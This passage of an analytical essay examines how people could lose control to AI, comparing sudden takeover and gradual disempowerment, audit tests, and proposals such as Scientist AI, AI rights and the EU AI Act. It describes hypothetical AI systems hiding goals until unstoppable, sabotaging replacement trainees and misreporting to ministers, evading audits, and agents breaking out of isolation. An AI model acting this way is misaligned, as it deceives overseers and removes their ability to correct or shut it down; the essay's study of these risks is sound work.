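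Suppose a transport ministry discovers that its AI has been steering contracts to a firm that makes weather instruments. The system might want the instruments, or the minister might own shares in the firm. Investigators could try several things:

- They could change what the suspected master wants. If the minister sells the shares and the contracts move elsewhere, the system was probably serving him. If they stay put, it probably wasn't.
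- They could see whether the system switches to a rival firm that makes better sensors, as the chatbot with the weather goal would switch from satellites to buoys.
- They could search the instructions and training data for signs that someone put the preference there.

A secret loyalty would be the hardest to identify. To almost everyone at the ministry it would look like misalignment, since the system would be disobeying its official users for a purpose that none of them had given it. Only the person who planted the loyalty would know that the system was obeying him, and he would want everyone else to blame an accident of training. A system with its own goals might also help a usurper because he offered it more computers and fewer auditors. He might find out too late that it had obeyed him only while it needed him.

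### Why remedies conflict

It matters which danger is greater, because some protections against one of them make the other worse.

| Measure | Against a machine with its own goals | Against people with obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict obedience to whoever is in charge | Helps | Makes it worse |
| Refusing illegal orders | Could become an excuse to resist correction | Helps |
| Keeping the best systems in very few hands | Leaves fewer places for it to escape from | Makes it worse |
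| Giving many groups equally good systems | Leaves more systems to watch | Helps |
| Outside inspection for hidden goals and loyalties | Helps | Helps |

Strict obedience is the clearest example. If developers could always correct or stop a system, a goal it had acquired in training would do limited damage, but the same system would carry out a coup for anyone who gained control of it. The third row has a similar problem. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that warnings about godlike machines serve the people who build them, by casting them as guardians who need huge investment, little regulation and concentrated decision-making power. The warnings could be true whatever the builders' motives, but his argument is a good reason to be suspicious of proposals to deal with a dangerous machine by letting one company or agency keep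 it.

Davidson and colleagues favour systems that obey most instructions but refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. This would stop a general who ordered robots to arrest the parliament. It would work less well against an elected leader who first had the parliament change the law and then gave only lawful orders. To stop that leader, the system would have to refuse lawful orders that it judged undemocratic. It would then be overruling an elected government, which strict obedience was supposed to prevent.

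## How influence could become control

A system's influence becomes control when people can no longer reverse what it does. If a port authority finds that the AI drafting its permits has been favouring ships with weather sensors, it can cancel those permits, drop the supplier and go back to drafting permits by hand. As long as the authority can do this, the system has only influence over the port.

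*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to the whole of society. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and cannot realistically regain it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. For example, a city depends on the software behind its traffic lights, but police officers can direct traffic if it fails.

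*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without a machine gaining it. If the ordering programs of a hundred supermarkets reacted to each other and left the shelves empty, shoppers couldn't get food, but no program would be in charge of the food supply. Chin and colleagues add that it matters whose control we mean, and at what level. The shipping company's owners might lose control of their fleet while the port authority kept control of the port. People often recover from losses like these. The two best-known arguments about AI and control are attempts to explain how nearly everyone could lose control permanently.

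### The sudden route

In the sudden route, one system with its own goals gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and acts before anyone can stop it. Bostrom developed this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a bleaker version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It needs five premises:

1. Developers build a system that is far better than people at planning, research, persuasion and breaking into computers.
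2. The system has a goal that conflicts with what people need, and its developers don't correct it in time.
3. The system expects people to try to stop it, so it hides the conflict until they can't.
4. It gains a lead that neither people nor other AI systems can close.
5. It uses this lead to make its position permanent.

The system would not need full autonomy, because the conflicting goal could come from training or a careless instruction. If its owners had chosen the goal and still wanted it, the same lead would give them control instead, as in a coup with obedient AI. Instrumental convergence would give the system reason to hide the conflict and make its position permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's claim that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences".

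The lead is harder to establish, and it depends largely on how fast AI improves. Suppose the best system is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, and the rival could probably help people contain it. If AI doubles in ability every half-month, the leader is 12 doublings ahead, or about 4,000 times as capable. The evidence from 2026 did not show that AI research was accelerating in this way.

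The argument needs all five premises, so one weak premise can greatly lower the overall probability. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Lowering only the chance of a decisive lead, to 10%, reduces the result to about 4%. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he thinks the case for expecting this is speculative.

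### The gradual route

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a takeover. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems need human work and thought.
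3. If machines replace that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely. For example, a rich industry can buy favourable laws and then grow richer.
6. Together, these changes could leave people unable to command resources or influence what happens.

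People have influence without trying when those in power need their work. A factory owner who doesn't care about her workers still has to pay them enough to turn up and stop using a machine that keeps injuring them. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it. The workers and soldiers have this influence even if they can't vote, but they lose it when the owner and the general no longer need them.

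Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI even when nobody wants the overall result. A law firm that keeps its human researchers will lose clients to rivals that use AI and charge a third as much. Competition also pushes firms to let AI make decisions without human approval. A trading company that makes a director approve every purchase will be slower than one that doesn't, so over time the companies with the least human oversight may win the most business.

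Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change which ideas spread through culture. Until recently, people had to write every song and tell every joke, so nothing could spread unless it appealed to someone who made it. If programs write the songs and choose who hears them, people will only listen, and some songs may spread by exploiting listeners' weaknesses.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people might grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrank, from absolute disempowerment, in which they could no longer secure even what they needed to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as involving many AI systems and having no single defining event. People may therefore have no clear moment at which to recognize the danger and refuse to go along.

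### A state that lives on AI

The state is perhaps the most important case, because people would normally turn to it for protection from the other changes. A hypothetical democracy collects $100 billion a year in revenue. Over twenty years, AI takes over most of the work, and the number of people with jobs falls to a quarter of what it was.

| Source of revenue | At the start | Twenty years later |
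|---|---|---|
| People's wages and spending | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| AI firms | $5 billion | $70 billion |
| Everything else | $15 billion | $10 billion |

At the start, even a selfish finance minister has reason to pay for education. Suppose a training programme costs $1 billion a year and raises workers' earnings by $4 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $1.2 billion, more than it spent. Twenty years later, the same programme reaches a quarter as many workers and raises earnings by $1 billion, so the treasury gets back only $0.3 billion. The minister may still fund it out of kindness or to win votes, but she no longer has a financial reason to.

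Bargaining power also shifts from workers to AI firms. At the start, a month-long strike by half of all workers would have cost the treasury about $3.3 billion. Twenty years later, the same strike would cost it about $0.8 billion. By then, the largest AI firm pays half the AI taxes, so a threat to move abroad would put $35 billion a year in revenue at risk.

Elections continue, and nobody rigs them. But any party that wants stricter rules for AI firms has to explain how it would pay for hospitals if the firms left. After a few defeats, the parties stop proposing such rules and compete over how to divide the money. Citizens may live comfortably on public payments, and they still vote on many things, but rarely on where the state gets its income.

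Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and argues that these states lose their incentive to look after their people. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens but does not let them choose their government, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway also has a lot of oil but is still a democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

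The Norwegian example supports the paper's advice to pass AI taxes early, while governments still have reason to serve their citizens. But if the AI sets its own objectives, taxing it also makes the government depend on it for revenue. A state funded by AI could need its citizens even less than an oil state does, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and its offices.

Whether the state has lost control depends on whether it could stop relying on AI. Suppose it once employed 16,000 benefits officers and now employs 125 who know how to do the work without AI. If everyone who knows the work can train one new person a year, the number doubles annually and reaches 16,000 after seven years. The government has to keep paying benefits during that time, so it must pay for both the AI and the new officers. This is possible in principle, but if no government can afford to start,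 or if each one cancels its predecessor's plan, people have no realistic way to reverse the change.

### What a machine's own goals would add

This case doesn't require a machine that sets its own goals. The firms want profits, the minister wants a balanced budget, the citizens want their payments, and the AI does what they ask. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that the gradual route can happen without a deliberate grab for power. People could try to take back power from owners of AI firms who used their position to dictate laws, but there would be nobody to remove if nobody had dictated anything.

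A machine with its own goal would make the change harder to reverse. Ordinary software wouldn't resist if the state trained 16,000 people to replace it. But a benefits system whose goal was a complete weather record might set the trainees unfair tests and exaggerate their mistakes in its reports to the minister. Its decisions would also increasingly serve that goal. If the system had no goal of its own, some of the decisions that people had given up might still turn out well for them. With the weather goal, it would direct every spare dollar to sensors, and if copies of it worked in several ministries, they could coordinate.

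The two routes could also combine. A system waiting for a decisive advantage could gain most of it through the gradual route, and would only have to behave well in the meantime. For example, it would not need to break into the power grid if a government was about to put it in charge of the grid.

On the other hand, an AI that plans to take control could be easier to oppose than a gradual growth in dependence on AI, because people unite more readily against an enemy. Discovering one plot might make a government remove AI from offices after years of warnings about dependence had failed to persuade it.

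### Limits on physical power

Milton Mueller, a critic of AGI, objects that intelligence does not bring unlimited physical power. A machine can calculate an orbit for a satellite, but it needs a rocket, fuel and a launch site to put the satellite there. People own and guard these, and can refuse to supply them.

Physical experiments also take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that major experimental breakthroughs take months or years, which would turn an intelligence explosion into "an explosion in slow motion". An AI might design a hundred new batteries in an afternoon, but someone would still have to charge and discharge them for months to find out how they age. The paper concludes that the immediate danger is how much control a system has over critical infrastructure, not how intelligent it is. A system that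 could manipulate people into helping it would still have to get past institutional and technical barriers, such as a rule that two people must approve a command.

Defenders of the sudden route can answer that powerful people don't do much physical work either. A president commands an army without driving a tank, because other people carry out her orders. A machine with money could hire a hundred contractors, none of whom would need to know what the others were building. It would still depend on the contractors cooperating and not telling one another about their work.

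The paper gives two exceptions to its argument. First, a system could test ideas and gain control quickly in digital fields. Second, the proposed safeguards could not stop a system that got round them before anyone responded and used the machinery as soon as it gained control. Many power stations, pipelines and banks already run on software, so the limits on a system's physical power are weakest where people have connected the most equipment to computers.

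Given Mueller's objection, a system that starts with only a server is much less likely to gain a decisive lead. The objection is weak against the gradual route, in which people hand over the equipment themselves because machines operate it more cheaply.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and control to remain mainly with people and organisations. After researchers develop a model, companies have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage limits how fast the transformation can happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

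Some researchers argue that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so people have many opportunities to shape the effects. They don't think self-improvement would change this, because many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, such as the licence required to practise medicine, which a program can't get by rewriting its own code.

They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The experiment in which an AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers is slight evidence against this prediction, because participants gave up their own money, though only pennies and for a good cause.

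Slow adoption protects people less from misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can use a technology to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An AI that attacks on its own initiative wouldn't have to wait either. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single barrier.

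The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not be a continuation of past technologies. Electricity spread slowly, but it never replaced the people who decided how to use it. If AI can replace the people who decide how to use it, we can't tell from the slow spread of earlier inventions whether people will still be making those decisions once AI is widespread.

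Slow adoption is also compatible with the gradual route, which took twenty years in our imaginary state. The extra time helps only if people use it to keep their ability to change course. Slow institutions can be as slow to give up a system as they were to adopt it. A country that takes thirty years to put AI in charge of its air traffic might take another thirty to remove it.

### Whether people would resist

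Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of how people respond to threats. He examines two, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, with society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks they ignore strikes, political movements and conflict, any of which could slow the process or change its direction.

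He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Even a sound bank fails if its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause major upheaval before the AI exists. In our imaginary state, workers who foresaw the next twenty years would do best to strike at the beginning, when a month's strike still cost the treasury $3.3 billion.

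But they would also have the least reason to strike at the beginning, when most of them would still have jobs and AI would be making their shopping cheaper. Jedlička's argument suggests that people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that they would resist early enough or succeed.

Voters could also resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026) accepts that corporations built around AI systems might come to control a large part of the economy, but argues that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could tax the corporations and redistribute the money. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that people can refuse to use AI, states can ban or nationalise it, and the companies that own it can limit what it does. But AI may develop faster than regulators can act, and may shape what citizens believe before public institutions notice.

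*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect democracies to keep this kind of power in check. It quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that even with universal suffrage, American voters "were powerless against owners". This is too strong, because voters in many countries have won pensions, taxes on the rich and limits on working hours against powerful owners' wishes. But most of those voters were also workers whom the owners needed, so we can't tell how much they would have won with votes alone.

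Governments in rich countries spend a great deal on retired people, who no longer work, partly because they vote. This suggests that people without jobs could go on receiving an income from the state. The example is weaker evidence that they could keep control, because pensioners live among younger voters who expect to need pensions themselves, and human officials still carry out what parliament decides.

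The owners of AI firms would probably keep their leverage longest, because they could switch their systems off. If they kept it, the main danger would be the concentration of wealth and power that Carvalho describes. But competition limits owners too, because one who paused her system for a year to check its decisions could lose her customers to rivals. If she relied on the system's own reports about its work, she might not know enough to direct it.

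### Signs that control is slipping

Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, distinguishes formal human authority from effective human control. He expects people to lose control gradually while keeping their formal authority. When an agent does a narrow task well, people give it more tools, and as it becomes more reliable, they supervise it less. Each step can be sensible, but by the end the people who are legally in charge may be unable to change what happens.

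Chin and colleagues' analysis helps explain what those people would have lost. To be in control, they need to be able to set and change goals, observe what is happening, decide on a response and carry it out. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and subordinates whose goals fit with theirs. If a parliament got all its statistics from AI and had only AI to enforce the law, it could still set goals by passing any law it wanted, but it would have little beyond that formal authority.

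Auditors could look for the difference with practical tests:

| Test | Effective control | Only formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Slip known errors into the system's proposals | Officials catch most of them | Officials approve most of them |
| Run an office without AI for a week | Work slows down but continues | Work stops, or nobody dares to try |
| Replace the supplier | Takes months | No other supplier can read the records |
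| Pass a law that AI firms oppose | The firms change what they do | The government backs down or can't enforce it |

Clerks in Poland's job centres hardly ever overruled their computer. The test with known errors could have shown whether they agreed with it or just deferred to it. If an auditor had slipped 50 obviously wrong results into their files and they had corrected 45, their low rate of overrides would have been reassuring. If they had corrected only five, their power to overrule the computer would have offered little protection against its mistakes. Poland later abandoned the system, which shows that the state still had effective control even if its clerks did not.

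Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, such as AI's share of the economy. These are useful warnings, but they measure dependence, and a country could depend heavily on AI while keeping enough trained people to do without it. Tracking how long it would take to return to human work would be more informative. If an office could have switched back in a month last year but would need six months this year, it is losing control even if nothing has gone wrong.

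Testing offices one at a time could miss the problem, because ten ministries might each pass the one-week test by calling in the same 500 retired officials, who couldn't help all ten at once. Fortunato compares Europe's AI Act, which concentrates on individual models, to the rules before the financial crisis, when regulators examined individual banks instead of the whole financial system.

These tests work best against drift, because ordinary software has no goal that would lead it to interfere with them. A system with its own goal might accept correction on any decision that didn't affect that goal. The weather system, for example, could let officials overrule it on pensions for years. Auditors would learn more by reversing many kinds of decision, including some that take computers, money or access away from the system, and checking that each reversal took effect.

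## Whether to build such systems, and on what terms to live with them

If people could permanently lose control of an AI system, the most direct protection is never to build one capable of taking control. Some researchers would instead build very capable AI without goals, or accept that some systems will have goals and offer them terms for living alongside people. Critics of the loss-of-control scenario would rather regulate what people do with AI.

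### Leaving them unbuilt

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI agents by how much of a program the model controls.

| What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|
| Produces output that doesn't affect the program's course | Everything |
| Chooses between set paths | What happens on each path |
| Chooses a tool and how to use it | Which functions the program performs |
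| Decides which steps to take and when to stop | Which functions are available |
| Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues would not build the systems in the last row of the table. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent that can write any code to book a flight still has someone else's goal, so it is not fully autonomous in Totschnig's sense. Mitchell and colleagues blur this difference when they cite his view that AGI would be fully autonomous and conclude that building AGI would conflict with their position.

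They base their case on a review of how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, and found that the risks grow as people give up more control. When developers decide which code an agent can use, they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can create a security hole the developers didn't foresee. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and it took people checking other warning systems to discover the mistake.

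All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. The break-in fits the researchers' warning, but it also shows how hard their rule would be to apply. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so they were nominally working within limits set in advance. A developer could comply with the rule until an agent found a way out.

Supporters of AGI reply that it could help to end hunger and climate change and make everyone richer. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over an AGI, and see no clear benefit in giving up all of it. Their argument is convincing for medical research, where a scientist can check a proposed drug before anyone takes it, but a trading firm would find it less convincing if its rivals had stopped checking their systems' trades.

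In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre argues for restricting systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because he thinks this combination poses the worst risks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a highly intelligent chatbot that acts only when asked is not autonomous, so neither has all three. Keep the Future Human calls AI that remains a controllable tool "Tool AI", and claims that it could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

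He would use liability to steer companies towards such tools. A company whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had been careful, and in some cases its leaders could face criminal charges. Ordinary liability would apply instead if the company showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

Governments would also cap the computing that goes into any model at 10^27 operations. Features built into the chips could enforce such limits. For example, a chip might need a new licence after a certain amount of use, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding the licence.

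Aguirre admits that better algorithms could force governments to lower the cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, developers would need only a ninth as many operations after two years to reach the same ability. Governments would then have to cut the cap from 10^27 operations to about 1.1 × 10^26 to keep the limit equally strict. If efficiency rises tenfold every year, they would have to cut it to 10^25 after two years, the level at which Aguirre's plan now only requires companies to start reporting.

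A country that stopped alone would also fear that its rivals would continue. Aguirre answers that the United States and China must each decide that nobody could control a superintelligence, so there is no race to win. Keep the Future Human compares this to the end of the Cold War, when both sides realised that nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker who met no retaliation. But a government that believes it can control its own AGI will still have a reason to race.

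In a published exchange with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that rapid automation could cause enough unrest to persuade governments to impose a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that such unrest has usually only delayed new machines, as with the Luddites, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest stays within borders, so if European workers won a ban, the United States and China might pull ahead. They would rather be ready to press for a ban after a serious AI accident.

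The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a different reason to halt the research. He argues that a superintelligence would threaten human freedom even if it were kind, because people who depend on a master's goodwill are not free.

### Intelligence without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hope to get much of the benefit of advanced AI without creating an agent. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only answer questions.

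It would have two parts. The first would propose theories that explain the available data. The second would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that fit the data well and are simple to describe. As in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to reroute a city's electricity, and the city asks a Scientist AI whether this could cause a blackout. Two theories of the grid fit the records equally well. The simpler one puts the risk at 1%, and the other, which takes one more bit to describe, puts it at 40%. The simpler theory gets two-thirds of the weight:

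(2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 14%

If the city's limit is 5%, it blocks the plan. A system that had settled on the simpler theory would have reported 1% and let the plan through. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI this way, as a guardrail on agents, and also as a research tool.

Even a forecast can affect events. Voters, for example, may react to a predicted election result. Developers could therefore ask the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist, so that it could not make its own predictions come true.

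But the users of Scientist AI could give it the goal it lacks, as the simple program did for the oracle in Armstrong's thought experiment about counting sand. Bengio and colleagues describe the same danger and propose that another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers for likely harm, and that security measures and laws deal with people who try to get round this screening.

The screen would probably catch a request for a bioweapon. It would be less likely to catch someone who asked how to get more weather stations, one harmless step at a time, and anyone who stole the system could remove the screen. Still, the goal would come from the user rather than the machine, so the likely result would be a person with a very powerful, obedient machine.

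Competition is another difficulty, because companies and armies will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that gives advice. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours agents and think only global coordination can stop this. They hope governments would agree on limits more easily if they could get new medicines without the risk. They had not shown that the method would work at full scale, and by 2025 researchers had tried the underlying techniques only on specialised theories that a fairly small network could generate.

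### Terms of coexistence

Totschnig thinks trying to control a superintelligence is probably a mistake. In 2019 he argued that the problem would be the political one of finding a way for people to live peacefully with other intelligent agents when each side could hurt the other. Attempts at control might even cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. For example, a machine that discovered a plan to erase it might attack first.

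In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) analyse this danger as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower it. The numbers in their example measure how well each side does.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
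| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

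Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people and AIs into this position. A company owns its AI and can erase it as soon as a better one is ready, and the police would take the company's side if the AI resisted. The company would get the benefit of the replacement, while everyone else would share the risk of retaliation.

One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted. In the example, humans might keep using AIs but treat them well enough to raise their payoff from 0 to 1,500, leaving 3,500 for humans. The AIs would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would bring them only 1,000. But this bargain is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 3,999, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. Humans would also have to give up something every year to honor the right, so the AIs might expect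 them to withdraw it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might sell a cancer treatment in return for computing time to pursue its own goal. Courts could enforce a deal of this size, but not a single broad promise of peace, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

We can add trade to their table. Suppose peace lets each side gain 300 a year from trade, and each side values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. The gains are then worth 300 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3,000 in total, which raises the value of peace to 6,000.

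| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 6,000, AIs 6,000 |

Each side now does better by trading if it expects the other to trade. This holds only if the trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side. If both sides were less patient and valued next year's gains at only 80% of this year's, the trade would be worth 1,500 and attacking would again be the better choice.

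Trade doesn't remove the danger of war, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. With these numbers, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If the trade were worth 7,000, a chance of just over one in six would be enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help by giving millions of people a shared expectation of how everyone else will behave.

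Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI, and property rights could make a dangerous system richer. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI without rights has little reason to obey the law, because a further threat will hardly deter it if it expects its owner to delete it anyway. An AI with property could lose it for breaking a rule, so they see property rights as the basis for imposing duties on AI.

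Even a good agreement might not last if the AI's goal changed. A machine that wanted computing time to study the weather might trade with people for years, then decide on reflection that it wanted something they couldn't sell. Totschnig believes machines could revise their goals in this way, so people and machines would have to keep renegotiating the terms of the coexistence he hopes for.

### When one side becomes far stronger

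Rory Svarc used the comparison with rival countries to argue that a conflict between people and AI need not end in destruction. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that countries stay at peace partly because they fear each other, and a vastly more powerful AI might have nothing to fear from people. They add that an AI would be more likely to become dangerous if people constantly deleted and replaced systems like it, which supports Totschnig's warning.

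A large difference in power would change the numbers in the table. Without trade, the two sides have 6,000 between them in peacetime, and an attack on a peaceful opponent destroys 1,000 of this. Suppose the AI becomes so strong that its attack would destroy only 100, even if people fought back. It could then take the remaining 5,900. It might also learn to make most of what it used to buy from people.

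| Situation | AI's payoff if both sides trade | AI's payoff if it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power, trade worth 3,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| AI far stronger, trade worth 3,000 | 6,000 | 5,900 |
| AI far stronger, trade worth 500 | 3,500 | 5,900 |

Peace between people and AI systems would depend almost entirely on whether people still had something the systems wanted to buy. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AI became better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could earn $1,000 an hour by designing chips. It would do better to pay someone $20 an hour to inspect a crane than to stop designing chips and do the inspection itself.

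But the AI could also run another copy of itself. In the bookkeeping example, that cost $4 an hour, so no customer would pay a person much more than $4 for the same work. Even if comparative advantage gave everyone something to sell, they might not earn enough to live on. People would earn more if computers were scarce, because the AI would then have more valuable uses for each copy.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some future systems might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Their proposal is mainly for AI of roughly human ability, with a wide margin either way. Bengio and colleagues expect an agreement with a self-preserving AI to hold only until the AI could win a fight. They compare AI, which companies are designing to do people's jobs, to an invasive species, which can replace a native species rather than depend on it as a predator depends on its prey.

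The expectation of a future imbalance could also undermine peace now. Suppose people believe that in five years the AI will be strong enough to attack them safely. Five years of trade are worth only about 1,200 to them, so peace is worth at most 4,200. Attacking now would bring them 5,000 if the AI was still peaceful. The AI could make the same calculation and prepare for their attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because it benefits both sides, but in our example trade avoids it only if people expect to remain useful.

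Other AI systems might restore the balance, as a simple model from Cappelen and colleagues illustrates. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 40% chance (an invented figure) of sharing human values. If there is only one, people have a 40% chance of a good future and a 60% chance of losing everything. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the friendly ones should end up with about 40% of all resources, which most people would prefer to the gamble. But the AIs might fight instead, and the friendly ones might be weaker if making a system safe also made it less capable.

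### Regulating people's use of AI

Critics of the AGI idea consider these negotiations a distraction. O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence partly to Turing's test, which treated a machine as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a written conversation. In his view, the test made intelligence look like something to measure, rank and eventually surpass. The critics would instead regulate particular uses of AI by people and companies, such as sorting unemployed people or setting air fares.

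This approach needs no theory of what a machine might want. It also deals directly with owners who use obedient AI to gain power. The other proposals could easily help such owners. If AIs could own property, for instance, a billionaire might hide his wealth by putting it in the name of a machine that obeyed him.

Salib and Goldstein object that laws designed to hold people responsible will fail once AIs can act without human oversight. In the Hugging Face incident, however, a court would know whom to question. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but OpenAI had built the agents, set the test and failed to contain them. The law already makes manufacturers pay for some defects they never intended. Such liability would help much less if a system had escaped its owner's control, or if the damage was far more than the owner could pay.

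Regulating uses might not prevent gradual disempowerment. *Keep the Future Human* questions whether regulation would stop companies from replacing their workers with AI or letting AI run the business. Governments could limit both, but they would have to decide that a use was harmful even when every customer and shareholder was happy with it.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates systems with "varying levels of autonomy", meaning some independence from human involvement. This definition is closest to directed autonomy. Under the Act, a system's objectives may be implicit and may differ from its intended purpose, so the Act covers a machine that acquired an unintended goal in training. But it doesn't ban systems that choose their own goals, and as Keep the Future Human points out, it would not directly stop anyone from developing a dangerous system.

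The Act will require human oversight of systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, once those duties take effect. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. But a clerk who has 60 files a day and time to check only 12 could rarely use these powers.

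The Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds them. The EU's AI Office can challenge their judgement.

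In the United States, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could warn a company that it was losing control of a system, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so no court could use the accord to make the company act on the warning.
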